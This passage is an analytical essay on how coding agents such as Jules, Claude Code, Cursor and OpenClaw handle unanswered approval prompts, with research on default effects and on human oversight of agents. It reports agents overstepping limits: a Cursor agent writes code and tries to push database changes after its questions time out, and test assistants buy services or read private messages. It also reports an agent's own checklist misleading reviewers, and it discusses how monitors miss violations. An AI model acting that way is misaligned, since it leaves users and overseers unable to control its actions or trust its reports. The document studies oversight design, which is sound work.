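| Jules (Google) | Approval of a plan | A timer; Google gives no length | Jules approves the plan |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Answers to multiple-choice questions about the task | 60 seconds for a time in mid-2026; now none unless the user sets one | Claude picks an answer and continues |
| Cursor | Permission to switch into or out of plan mode | 15 seconds | Cursor tells the agent that the user refused |
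| Cursor | Answers to questions about a plan | A timer that Cursor was removing in June 2026 | The agent continues without the answers |
| OpenClaw | Permission to run a command or use a plugin | Ten minutes for some requests | Denial or approval, depending on the settings; OpenClaw plans to make it always denial |

### Preferences and permissions

Anthropic distinguishes two reasons for Claude to stop and consult a user. Claude may need permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, or it may have a clarifying question, such as which database to use for a new project. If Claude guesses wrong instead of asking, the developer can lose files in the first case but usually just has to redo some work in the second.

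The difference between questions and approval requests is less clear in practice. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes an interface for building products on its coding agent, Codex. The interface has one kind of request for approving commands and another for asking the user short questions. But before Codex uses a connected app in a way that has side effects, it may ask for approval through the question tool, with Accept, Decline and Cancel as the options. A product that put a timer on every question would then also put one on some approval requests.

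Claude Code's users ran into a similar problem in mid-2026, when an update made Claude answer its own multiple-choice questions after 60 seconds without a response. One developer complained in the blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again* that 60 seconds was too short. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who maintains the question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. A user in the same discussion agreed, having left Claude with what should have been hours of work and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question.

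Thariq apologised for the rollout, which he thought should have been optional and announced. He also wrote that he hadn't really intended the question tool as a safety gate, but it had become one for some users. This makes sense if they have switched off most permission prompts, because a question about the plan may be their only chance to object before the agent acts.

In July, Anthropic turned the timer off by default. Users can still set one, but it runs only while nobody is interacting with the question (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). The setting doesn't apply to permission prompts, which stay open until the user answers.

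### Jules and its automated critic

Google's coding agent Jules copies a project into a virtual machine, separate from the developer's computer, and writes a plan before it changes any code. The user can read each step, ask for changes and click to approve. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, there is "no need to babysit" because Jules will eventually approve the plan itself if the user leaves the page.

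This is management by exception, but users don't know how long they have to object. Someone who leaves to check a detail in another window could come back to find that Jules has started. But Jules works on a copy of the code, so the main harm from a bad plan should be wasted time until somebody accepts the finished changes.

In January 2026, Google added a second agent to critique and refine every plan that doesn't require human intervention, before Jules writes any code (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. It isn't clear whether the critic also checks plans that Jules showed to a user who then left.

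If the 9.5% is a relative reduction, which is the natural reading, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. If Google means percentage points, it would fall to 10.5%. Google doesn't give the original rate, the number of tasks or its definition of failure, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

Even a large reduction wouldn't show whether the critic can stand in for the user. A plan can succeed technically and still do something the user didn't want, such as replacing a library that a colleague depends on. The critic may be good at noticing a missing step but, like Claude Code's classifier in Yang and colleagues' tests, it can't enforce a limit that nobody has told it about. A useful comparison would give the critic and users the same plans, including some that would work but exceed the request.

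### When a refusal removes a safeguard

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In its plan mode, the agent is supposed to discuss a task without editing files, and it must ask the user before it switches modes. A support reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, about version 3.14.7, confirms that the request expires after 15 seconds. If it expires while the user is in another program, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch. Notifications can alert the user but don't extend the time limit.

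When a request to switch modes expires, the effect of treating silence as refusal depends on the direction of the switch. If the agent asked to leave plan mode and start editing, a refusal keeps it from changing files, which is safe but can be annoying. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user had already told the agent to go ahead when the request expired. The agent then received a message that the user had rejected the switch and that it should not try again, so it stayed in plan mode.

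"Deny on silence" is cautious only if refusing leaves the agent with less freedom than approving would. When an agent asks to enter plan mode, a refusal leaves it in a mode where it can edit. The person who started the 15-second thread had explicitly requested plan mode and turned to another task, then returned to find that the agent had recorded a rejection. In *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing*, a user of a February 2026 version described ignoring a similar request and finding that the agent had built the feature without planning it first.

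According to the support reply about the 15-second limit, users can avoid it by selecting plan mode themselves before submitting a task or by having Cursor approve mode switches automatically. Automatic approval keeps users from accidentally refusing a switch to plan mode, but it applies to every mode change, so the agent can also leave plan mode without asking.

Expired questions about the plan itself have caused a more serious fault. In February 2026, a user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that the agent built the plan after its questions expired, even though it was still in plan mode, and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's support called this a known issue and suggested answering the questions before the timeout, which puts the user under time pressure.

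By June, Cursor's support was telling users that recent builds no longer had a timer on the agent's questions. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* describes a test in which a user left questions open in three ways: untouched, with an option selected but not submitted, and with an answer partly typed. The questions still expired in all three cases, and the agent received a message that the user had skipped them. Support agreed that this shouldn't have happened and passed the cases to Cursor's engineers.

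Losing a partly typed answer matters most for how people decide. Someone who clicks a ready-made option finishes in time, but someone who starts typing why none of the options is right can lose the explanation. A timer like this makes it easier to accept the agent's framing of the problem than to dispute it. Yuguo (2026) suggested a visible countdown, which would warn people but might also make them rush.

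Forum reports can't show how often any of this happens, but they show why logs should record expired requests separately from refusals. If Cursor counted the expired requests to switch modes as rejections, its users would appear more sceptical than they are.

### Expired permissions in OpenClaw

Jules's plans and Cursor's mode switches affect what an agent may do later. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had a rule that could approve a specific action if the user didn't respond. Its users can receive the same approval prompt in several places, such as a web page and a chat app, and may be away from the computer when it arrives.

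A setting determines what happens when OpenClaw needs approval and can't reach anyone. OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, a third-party guide, lists three choices: block the command, allow it only if it matches a list of permitted commands, or allow everything. The example configuration in OpenClaw's *exec approvals*, from June 2026, uses the first. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals* acknowledges that the setting could also apply when a prompt reached someone who didn't answer in time, so it could take effect while a user was still reading the command. Plugins had a separate option to treat a timed-out request as approved.

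That July 2026 design document would let an action run only after an explicit approval. A request could end as allowed, denied, expired or cancelled, and the last three would stop the action. An answer that arrived exactly at the deadline would be too late. Restarting OpenClaw would cancel any pending request, and a later "yes" couldn't run the action. If two people or devices answered, the first answer would stand. OpenClaw would record the outcome and the reason for it, and keep that record for 30 days, so a user who missed a request could see that it had expired rather than been denied.

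It is unclear whether OpenClaw has made the change to timeouts. The design leaves it for the last of five stages and requires explicit approval from the project's owners or security reviewers, because some users may depend on the old behaviour.

OpenClaw's *Codex timeouts and turn settlement*, from September 2026, gives a ten-minute approval window for one kind of request. The agent can't change that window through the inputs it writes. Any approval also lapses when the run or tool that requested it closes. This prevents a late answer from authorising an action after circumstances have changed. For example, a developer who would approve deleting a folder at noon might not approve it at one o'clock, after a colleague has saved new work there.

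### One request under three rules

Suppose an agent asks at noon to delete an old table from a team's shared database. The developer is at lunch until one. There is a 1% chance that colleagues still need the table, in which case restoring it will take them 20 hours. If the agent doesn't delete a table that nobody needs, the developer will spend 20 minutes restarting that part of the job.

| If silence means | By one o'clock | Expected cost of the absence | Who bears it |
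|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The table is gone | 12 minutes (1% of 20 hours) | The colleagues |
| Deny | The table is still there, and the job is unfinished | About 20 minutes (99% of 20 minutes) | The developer |
| Wait | The table is still there, and the agent has been idle for an hour | An hour's delay | The developer and anyone waiting for the job |

Approval has the lowest expected loss of time here, but the loss falls on colleagues who never saw the request rather than on the person who went to lunch. The 12 minutes is an average over 99 cases in which nothing happens and one in which the colleagues lose 20 hours. If the chance of harm is above about 1.6%, denial has a lower expected loss than approval. At 5%, the expected loss is an hour for approval and 19 minutes for denial.

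When a request waits, somebody eventually judges it, an advantage the table leaves out. How much this helps depends on how well that person spots dangerous requests. A developer who caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce the expected damage from 12 minutes to just over ten. The hour's delay also matters less if the agent can do other work in the meantime.

The rule for unanswered prompts also affects people who are at their desks. If silence means denial, a developer who wants the job to continue has to approve before the prompt expires, and taking time to read the command risks a refusal and having to restart the job. If silence means approval, only a developer with doubts has to hurry. Denial by default protects an absent user from an unwanted deletion, but it may push a present user to approve quickly, especially since people in a hurry can rely more on a machine's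 suggestion, as the pathologists did.

Designers can reduce this pressure without changing how the agent handles silence. They can stop the timer when the developer begins to respond, or let the developer reopen an expired request with one click. Developers have less reason to rush when they can easily reverse a denial.

### Why people keep a default

The silence rule decides the outcome when someone is away, but it also has a psychological influence on someone who is present. Most of the relevant research on that influence comes from outside software. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation across European countries. Consent rates ranged from 4% to 28% in four countries where people had to opt in, and from 86% to nearly 100% in seven where people counted as donors unless they opted out.

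These national rates mainly show what happens when people don't answer. Someone who had never thought about donation counted as willing in Austria and unwilling in Germany. Actual donations, which also depend on families and hospitals, differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that making donation the default raised actual donations by about 16%.

They also ran an online experiment with 161 people, all of whom saw the question. Among those who imagined moving to a state where the default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to donate. When donating was the default, 82% did, and when people had to choose with no default, 79% did. The choice was more like a prompt with a preselected button than one that expires, and the results show that a default can influence people even when changing it takes very little work.

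Johnson and Goldstein offered three explanations for why people stick with defaults. First, people can accept a default without the effort of working out what they want. Second, they may assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the best choice. Third, they tend to treat the default as what they already have, and to feel what they would lose by leaving it more strongly than what they would gain.

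All three explanations could apply to a message that an agent will start in 30 seconds unless the user stops it. Stopping the agent takes effort. The user may also take the countdown as a sign that the product's maker considers the plan safe, and may see stopping as a loss of progress on the task. A message that the agent will cancel the plan in 30 seconds unless the user approves it would reverse both the implied recommendation and the reference point. If effort matters most, a "stop" button that makes stopping as easy as approving should help, but it would do little for users who take the countdown as advice.

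### How large the effect is

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices toward it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a yes-or-no choice, this is roughly like raising the share of people who pick an option from 50% to 77%.

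Results varied widely around the average. Most of the studies found that people favoured the default, but several found no significant effect and two found the opposite. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and in consumer choices than in environmental ones. These findings can't reliably predict how defaults would affect users of coding agents, who may know far more about a proposed command than a shopper knows about an insurance policy.

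Publication bias is another reason for caution. Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one type. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations but acknowledged some publication bias.

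Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data later that year in their reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Their statistical models allowed for the possibility that null results were missing, and the estimated average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval that included zero. They judged the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. They also noted that effects varied greatly, so particular nudges could work well even if the average was close to zero.

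Given the dispute, 0.68 looks more optimistic than cautious as an estimate for people who are present and reading. The dispute doesn't affect the case of the absent developer, whose table is deleted under an approval rule even if the psychological evidence is weak.

### Deadlines and defaults together

A deadline could make people more likely to accept a default, because people short of time have more reason to avoid the effort of choosing. But it can also make people choose when they would otherwise have put off the decision. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Consumer Choice Deferral* (1999), Ravi Dhar and Stephen Nowlis let people choose between products or postpone the decision. Time pressure made people less likely to postpone when the options were closely matched, but made little difference when one option was clearly better.

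For a developer, a closely matched choice might be whether to approve a command that looks useful but slightly odd. Without a time limit, the developer might put off answering and check with a colleague. A time limit could bring an answer sooner, but the shopping experiments don't show whether it would be "yes" or "no". Also, a shopper who postpones a purchase gets no product, while an agent's request left unanswered can be approved if the tool treats silence as consent.

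No published experiment on agents' approval prompts appears to have varied both the deadline and what happens when a prompt goes unanswered. One could randomly assign developers to a short or a long deadline, and tell half of each group that silence means approval and the other half that it means denial. Every group would see the same safe actions and the same deliberately inserted unsafe ones. If hurrying favours the outcome that silence would produce, approval rates in the two halves should differ more under the short deadline.

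The researchers would have to count people's answers separately from expired requests. The poor reviewer in the earlier example had a 13.6% catch rate and a 2% false denial rate. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests expire, including two of the ten unsafe ones. If silence means approval, the logged approval rate is 98% and the catch rate is 11%. If silence means denial, the approval rate drops to 78% and the catch rate rises to 31%, while the false denial rate rises from under 2% to about 22%. The reviewer's decisions on the 800 answered requests are the same in both cases.

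## Three experiments that changed when agents ask or what reviewers see

Three experiments published in 2026 set no deadline. They changed whether people decide in advance, when they check an agent's work, or how much they can see about a request.

### Rules set in advance

Someone who is tired of prompts might prefer to set rules in advance, such as telling an agent never to delete anything. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such rules protect people from overreach. The analysis covers 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge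 pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. A second group approved or denied only the actions that a language model had flagged. The model let eight actions run and flagged ten, including all seven cases of overreach.

Participants in the third group first set rules for four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell under no rule and ran automatically.

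| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but more overreach got through. In Yan's adjusted estimates, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time, because people needed about half a minute to set them.

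### Asking to be asked

Most of the 140 rules left the decision for later, because participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of them. They chose "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants wanted the assistant to ask. "Never" would have been the better choice there, because every attempt to read private data that day was overreach, but participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

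The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "do it automatically" rules let 15 run. The remaining 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133. So participants had approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran when prompted.

If these participants had approved overreach at the 40.3% rate of people who saw every action, they would have allowed about 80 of the 199. They and the rules would together have blocked 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the 59.6% blocked in the group without rules, so the shortfall came from how people answered the prompts.

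The approval rate is high partly because of who saw which prompts. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so only the more willing participants answered them. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% figure covers everyone in the group, including those whose rules blocked an action.

Assignment wasn't entirely random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. Among the 94 participants randomly assigned at the start, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruitment doesn't explain the gap. However, only 16 of them had set rules.

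Yan didn't ask participants why they approved. They may have felt that they had already been careful when they set the rules, or taken each prompt as a sign that the assistant was following their instructions. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a prompt about the same kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. These participants may have been careless, or they may have reasonably changed their minds after seeing the details.

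Some of the overreach may also have been harmless or even welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight. In the group that saw every action, 88% allowed that call, and in the rules group, all 31 people who got the prompt approved it. When the call is excluded, people approved 32% of the overreach prompts without rules and 61% with them, so the difference doesn't depend on that one action.

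### Fewer prompts, but no better answers

The automated review group helps test whether people judge requests better when they get fewer of them. Its participants answered ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight. Seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and the instructions had said that the assistant would ask when unsure, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. They still blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw every request. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

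*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents. The supervision method had more effect on how many problem actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

People have little chance to habituate in a day with 18 prompts, so Yan's experiment couldn't show much benefit from preventing habituation. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts, so cutting 200 prompts to 100 might help even if cutting 18 to 10 doesn't.

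Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high sense of control. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar mismatch between confidence and performance among 36 people overseeing agents. These participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they detected varied considerably. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect. A company that asks users whether they feel in control could easily miss a weak approval process.

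Yan makes three suggestions that the experiment didn't test. The first is to show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. The second is to let them turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as one for messages to a particular person. The third, for reversible actions, is a short countdown after which the agent acts unless the user cancels. This might suit moving a promotional email to the trash, since the user can retrieve it, but not posting publicly that the user is away from home.

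### Checking an agent partway through

Agents can also interrupt people less by completing several steps before a person checks them together. Many agents ask for confirmation only at the end of a task. In an experiment with 48 people from a university community, researchers compared checks at the end with checks at selected points during the task.

The researchers had first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each and noticed a recurring cycle. People confirm whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they diagnose the problem by going back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then correct the agent by telling it what to change, and the agent redoes the work from that step. In five of the 40 trials, people missed an error. In three of those five, they had noticed an unexpected result but assumed the agent would fix it later.

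The researchers turned the cycle into a model that places checkpoints where they minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i, the next checkpoint comes after step j, and the agent gets each step right with probability p. The chance that all the steps in between are right is p^(j − i). The chance that the first error occurs at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). In simplified form, the expected time from step i is

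time to confirm at j

\+ p^(j − i) × expected time from step j

\+ the sum, over each possible m, of p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + expected time from step m − 1).

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. For each i, it chooses the checkpoint j with the lowest total. The full version lets each step have its own success rate and times.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time. It has about a 35% chance of completing the task without a mistake. If step 2 goes wrong and the only check comes at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. With a checkpoint after step 5, it redoes four. If step 9 goes wrong, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the earlier checkpoint only shortens the search for the mistake.

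In the main experiment, participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with a check at the end and once with the model's checkpoints. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error.

The checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

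Neither the time saving nor the preference measures how safe the approvals were. Most participants also agreed that checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, but that is an opinion, like the feeling of control in Yan's study. The researchers did not report catch rates and false denial rates, which are needed to measure safety.

The model also assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the step. That is reasonable for a shopping cart, but a checkpoint after step 5 doesn't help if step 3 deleted the only copy of a file. The model also places fewer checkpoints as agents become more accurate. In a simulated 16-step task, it put one after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one at the end when the agent got 99% right. If an action is irreversible, one rare mistake could outweigh all the time saved. The researchers acknowledge this and propose exploring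 compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, and this waiting made up 78% of the average completion time. The model counts it as lost time. A developer who does other work in the meantime loses less when an agent has to redo a few steps, but probably loses more from each interruption, so the best number of checkpoints for that developer could be lower than the model's estimate.

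### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Checking several steps together may also reveal a violation that the last step alone would not. Suppose a user tells an agent that customers' addresses must not leave the company. The agent copies the addresses into a spreadsheet, merges it with sales figures and saves the result as a quarterly summary. It then asks to send the summary to a supplier whom the user has approved. A prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

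In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested ways of revealing this kind of problem. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each with a different display. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

The simplest display was a prompt showing only the next action. Another added a chronological log of what the agent had done. The richest display, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeated the user's instructions and showed the exact action and what it would amount to when combined with the earlier steps. It also linked each claim to the evidence.

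People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the bare prompt, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. The median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds with the bare prompt to 33.2 seconds with the ledger. People took even longer with the log, which contained the same facts as the ledger but left them to work out how those facts fit together.

Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the evidence, and it is much less certain that the ledger's arrangement of it helps. After adjustment, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower than the log's, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger also did not improve results for violations that depended on several intermediate steps, where a summary should help most.

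### Better judgment or more refusals

The false denial rates help show whether people recognised unsafe requests better or just refused more of everything:

| | Bare prompt | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests denied (catch rate) | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 91 of 120 (75.8%) |
| Safe requests denied (false denial rate) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) |
| d' | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.19 |

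The bare prompt's rates convert to z(45.0%) = −0.126 and z(8.3%) = −1.383. By the formulas given earlier, their difference is d' = 1.26 and the negative of their average is c = 0.75. For the ledger, z(75.8%) = 0.701 and z(14.2%) = −1.073, so d' = 1.77 and c = 0.19.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to convert d' into a more familiar measure, the percentage of the time a reviewer would correctly pick the unsafe request when shown it beside a safe one. A d' of 1.26 corresponds to 81%, and a d' of 1.77 to almost 90%.

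The fall in c means people also became less inclined to approve. Half of the requests were unsafe, so if wrong approvals and wrong denials were equally bad, the best cutoff would be halfway between the two curves, where c is zero. People with the ledger came close to that cutoff, while people with the bare prompt were far too lenient. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance on AI as a cutoff that is too lenient for the stakes. If leaking customers' data is worse than delaying a file, even people with the ledger should have refused more often.

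People caught more unsafe requests with the ledger partly because they were better at telling them from safe ones (a higher d') and partly because they were more willing to refuse. If their false denial rate had stayed at the bare prompt's 8.3%, they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe requests at the ledger's d'. They caught 76%, but also refused more safe requests.

The change in c is better established than the change in d'. The 95% confidence intervals, which treat every decision as independent, are roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c and about zero to 1.1 for the rise in d'. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made 12 of the decisions. Stanislaw and Todorov also caution against pooling answers from people who differ in ability or in how readily they say yes, as these volunteers presumably did.

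Whether the ledger is worth using depends on how many requests are unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and error rates stayed the same, reviewers using the ledger would catch about three more of the ten unsafe requests in every 1,000, but they would also wrongly deny about 58 more safe requests and spend roughly 4.7 more hours reviewing. Error rates would probably change, however, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to become more lenient, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk.

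### When a clearer display misleads

More information doesn't always produce better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person used two displays. One showed an ordinary record of the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence.

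Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of answer imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

With the checklist, people who caught an error did so faster (in about 230 seconds instead of 271), but people who missed one were more confident in their wrong judgment (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The checklist was based on the agent's own reasoning, so it showed a green tick even when that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met. With only 12 participants, the study is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it identifies a danger in letting an agent supply the evidence for its own approval.

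The ledger relies on a separate monitor rather than the agent's account. The monitor tracks where each file's contents came from and compares the result with the user's instructions. In a test on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A reviewer who trusts its summary would tend to approve the violations it misses. Hossain and colleagues didn't give anyone a deliberately wrong summary, so it is unclear how often people would follow the links and notice the error.

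The monitor also reduced unsafe actions when it could block them automatically, without a reviewer. One of the two agents tested carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 malicious runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block what it can identify and sending the "unknown" cases to people with a note on what evidence is missing.

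### What a 20-second deadline might cut off

None of these three experiments set a deadline for decisions, so the effect of one has to be inferred from how long people took. The median was 16.3 seconds with the bare prompt and 33.2 seconds with the ledger, so more than half of the decisions would have met a 20-second deadline with the bare prompt, but fewer than half with the ledger. If people didn't change their pace, that deadline would cut off the most reviews with the ledger, the display that led to the fewest unsafe approvals.

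The harm from expired reviews would depend on whether the system approved or denied requests that went unanswered. Suppose half of the ledger reviews expired, safe and unsafe requests expired equally often, and people judged the rest as well as before. If expired requests were approved, 62% of unsafe requests would go through, more than with the bare prompt and no deadline. If they were denied, only 12% of unsafe requests would go through, but the false denial rate would rise from 14% to 57%.

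People who see a timer would probably hurry instead of letting so many requests expire. They seem most likely to skip the links to the evidence, because they can answer after reading only the summary. Several practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already skip an agent's displayed reasoning because it takes too much time or attention. Hurried reviewers might still do better with the ledger than with a bare prompt when the ledger's summary is right, but they would be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

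An experiment could test this by showing people both displays, with and without the 20-second limit, and making some of the summaries wrong. A team that bases a deadline on how long people take to answer prompts without evidence should measure again when it adds evidence, because a limit that gives people enough time to read one command may be too short for checking where a file came from.

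## Chrome's permission prompt that does not interrupt

Even with a better display, the reviewer still has to stop and answer. Google tried making some Chrome permission prompts easy to ignore, and treated no answer as a refusal. It tested this on more than 40 million users, far more than took part in any of the agent experiments.

The prompts ask whether a website may send notifications, which can appear on a phone or computer even when the site isn't open. In *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) found that these requests made up 74% of all Chrome's permission prompts in March 2020. They analysed more than 800 million notification requests shown to over 300 million users. People granted 10% of the requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones.

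### Denying a request and ignoring it

The original prompt left the page usable on desktop, but on Android it blocked the page until the user tapped "Allow" or "Block", left the page or dismissed the prompt another way.

Chrome distinguishes four responses to a notification request: granting it, denying it, dismissing it (closing the prompt without choosing) and ignoring it (leaving the page without touching the prompt). The site can send notifications only if the user grants the request. After a denial, the site can't ask again unless the user changes a setting. After an ignored request, it can ask again on the next visit. It can also do so after a dismissal, unless the user has dismissed three requests in a row on that site.

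On Android, where the prompt blocks the page, the average user granted 23% of requests and denied 54%, compared with 12% and 15% on desktop, where people dismissed or ignored most requests. Among requests that people either granted or denied, about 30% were granted on Android and 44% on desktop. Bilogrevic and colleagues believe that blocking had a significant influence, but they couldn't separate it from other differences, such as which sites people visit on their phones. There is no sign here that blocking pushes people toward granting requests rather than denying them. Someone who wants to read a page can get rid of the prompt just as fast by denying the request, and loses nothing they came for.

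### What the quiet version shows

When a site asks to send notifications, Chrome's quiet prompt on desktop shows a crossed-out bell in the address bar, with the words "Notifications blocked" if there is room. On Android, it shows a small bar that leaves the page usable. To allow notifications on desktop, the user clicks the bell and then "Allow for this site". If the user does nothing, the site doesn't get permission but can ask again on a later visit.

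In September 2019, Google tried several designs on small random samples of people using a test version of Chrome. Grant rates were 79% to 98% lower than with the old prompt. The designs Google chose cut them by 79% on desktop and 89% on Android. The old desktop prompt didn't block the page either, so the desktop result can't be due to removing a block. The new prompt is easy to ignore and therefore easy to miss, and accepting it takes an extra click.

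Careless grants are far too few to explain the 79% drop. In *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, Harbach (2024) asked desktop users why they had just allowed notifications. About 11% said they wanted the popup to go away, and 10% thought the site wouldn't work otherwise. Even if all those people would have been better off refusing, they were at most about 21% of those asked.

Microsoft ran into the same problem when it made quiet requests the default for every site in its Edge browser. Complaints about unwanted notifications fell, but so did acceptance on popular sites where many people had previously said yes. Some users couldn't work out how to turn notifications on. Microsoft (2021) therefore brought back the full prompt for sites whose requests people tend to accept.

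From the start, Chrome used the quiet prompt only if the user had chosen it in the settings, the user had denied three requests in a row within 28 days, or the site had an unusually high denial rate. On those sites, 30% of visitors still got the ordinary prompt so that Google could tell whether the site's requests had become more welcome.

### Where the missing denials went

For the main experiment, in March 2020, Google randomly chose 9% of eligible users on each platform to get the selective quiet prompts and another 9% to get only the old ones. Over ten days, it recorded more than 100 million responses on more than 70,000 sites. Averaged over users, the responses were:

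| | Desktop, old prompt only | Desktop, with quiet prompts | Android, old prompt only | Android, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 10.0% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |
| Dismissed (the remainder) | 35.9% | 34.3% | about 20% | about 22% |

The reductions that Google publicised, up to 30% for denials and under 5% for grants, are relative changes. On Android, denials fell by 17.6 percentage points, or 31% of their original level, and grants by one point, or 5%. On desktop, denials fell by 21% and grants by 2%. (The paper also gives reductions in denials of 22.5% and 30%, but assigns them to opposite platforms in two places, so the underlying rates are a better guide.)

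Most of the drop in Android denials was offset by ignored requests, which rose by 16 points. Little changed for the site that day, because it can't send notifications whether the user denies or ignores the request. Users who ignored the request saved a tap and could still change their minds, but they might be asked again.

On Android, grants rose from 26% to 33% of all yes or no answers, even though people granted slightly fewer requests. The share rose entirely because people who would have said no now didn't answer. Leaving unanswered requests out of an agent product's approval rate would likewise make people seem more willing to approve when they were only denying fewer requests.

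The 5% also understates the loss for the people and sites affected. Only 28% of Android users and 14% of desktop users had denied enough requests in a row to get quiet prompts everywhere, so the averages include many people who rarely or never saw a quiet prompt. Bilogrevic and colleagues also averaged over websites instead of users, and by that measure the Android grant rate fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of 9%.

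### A model that predicts the answer

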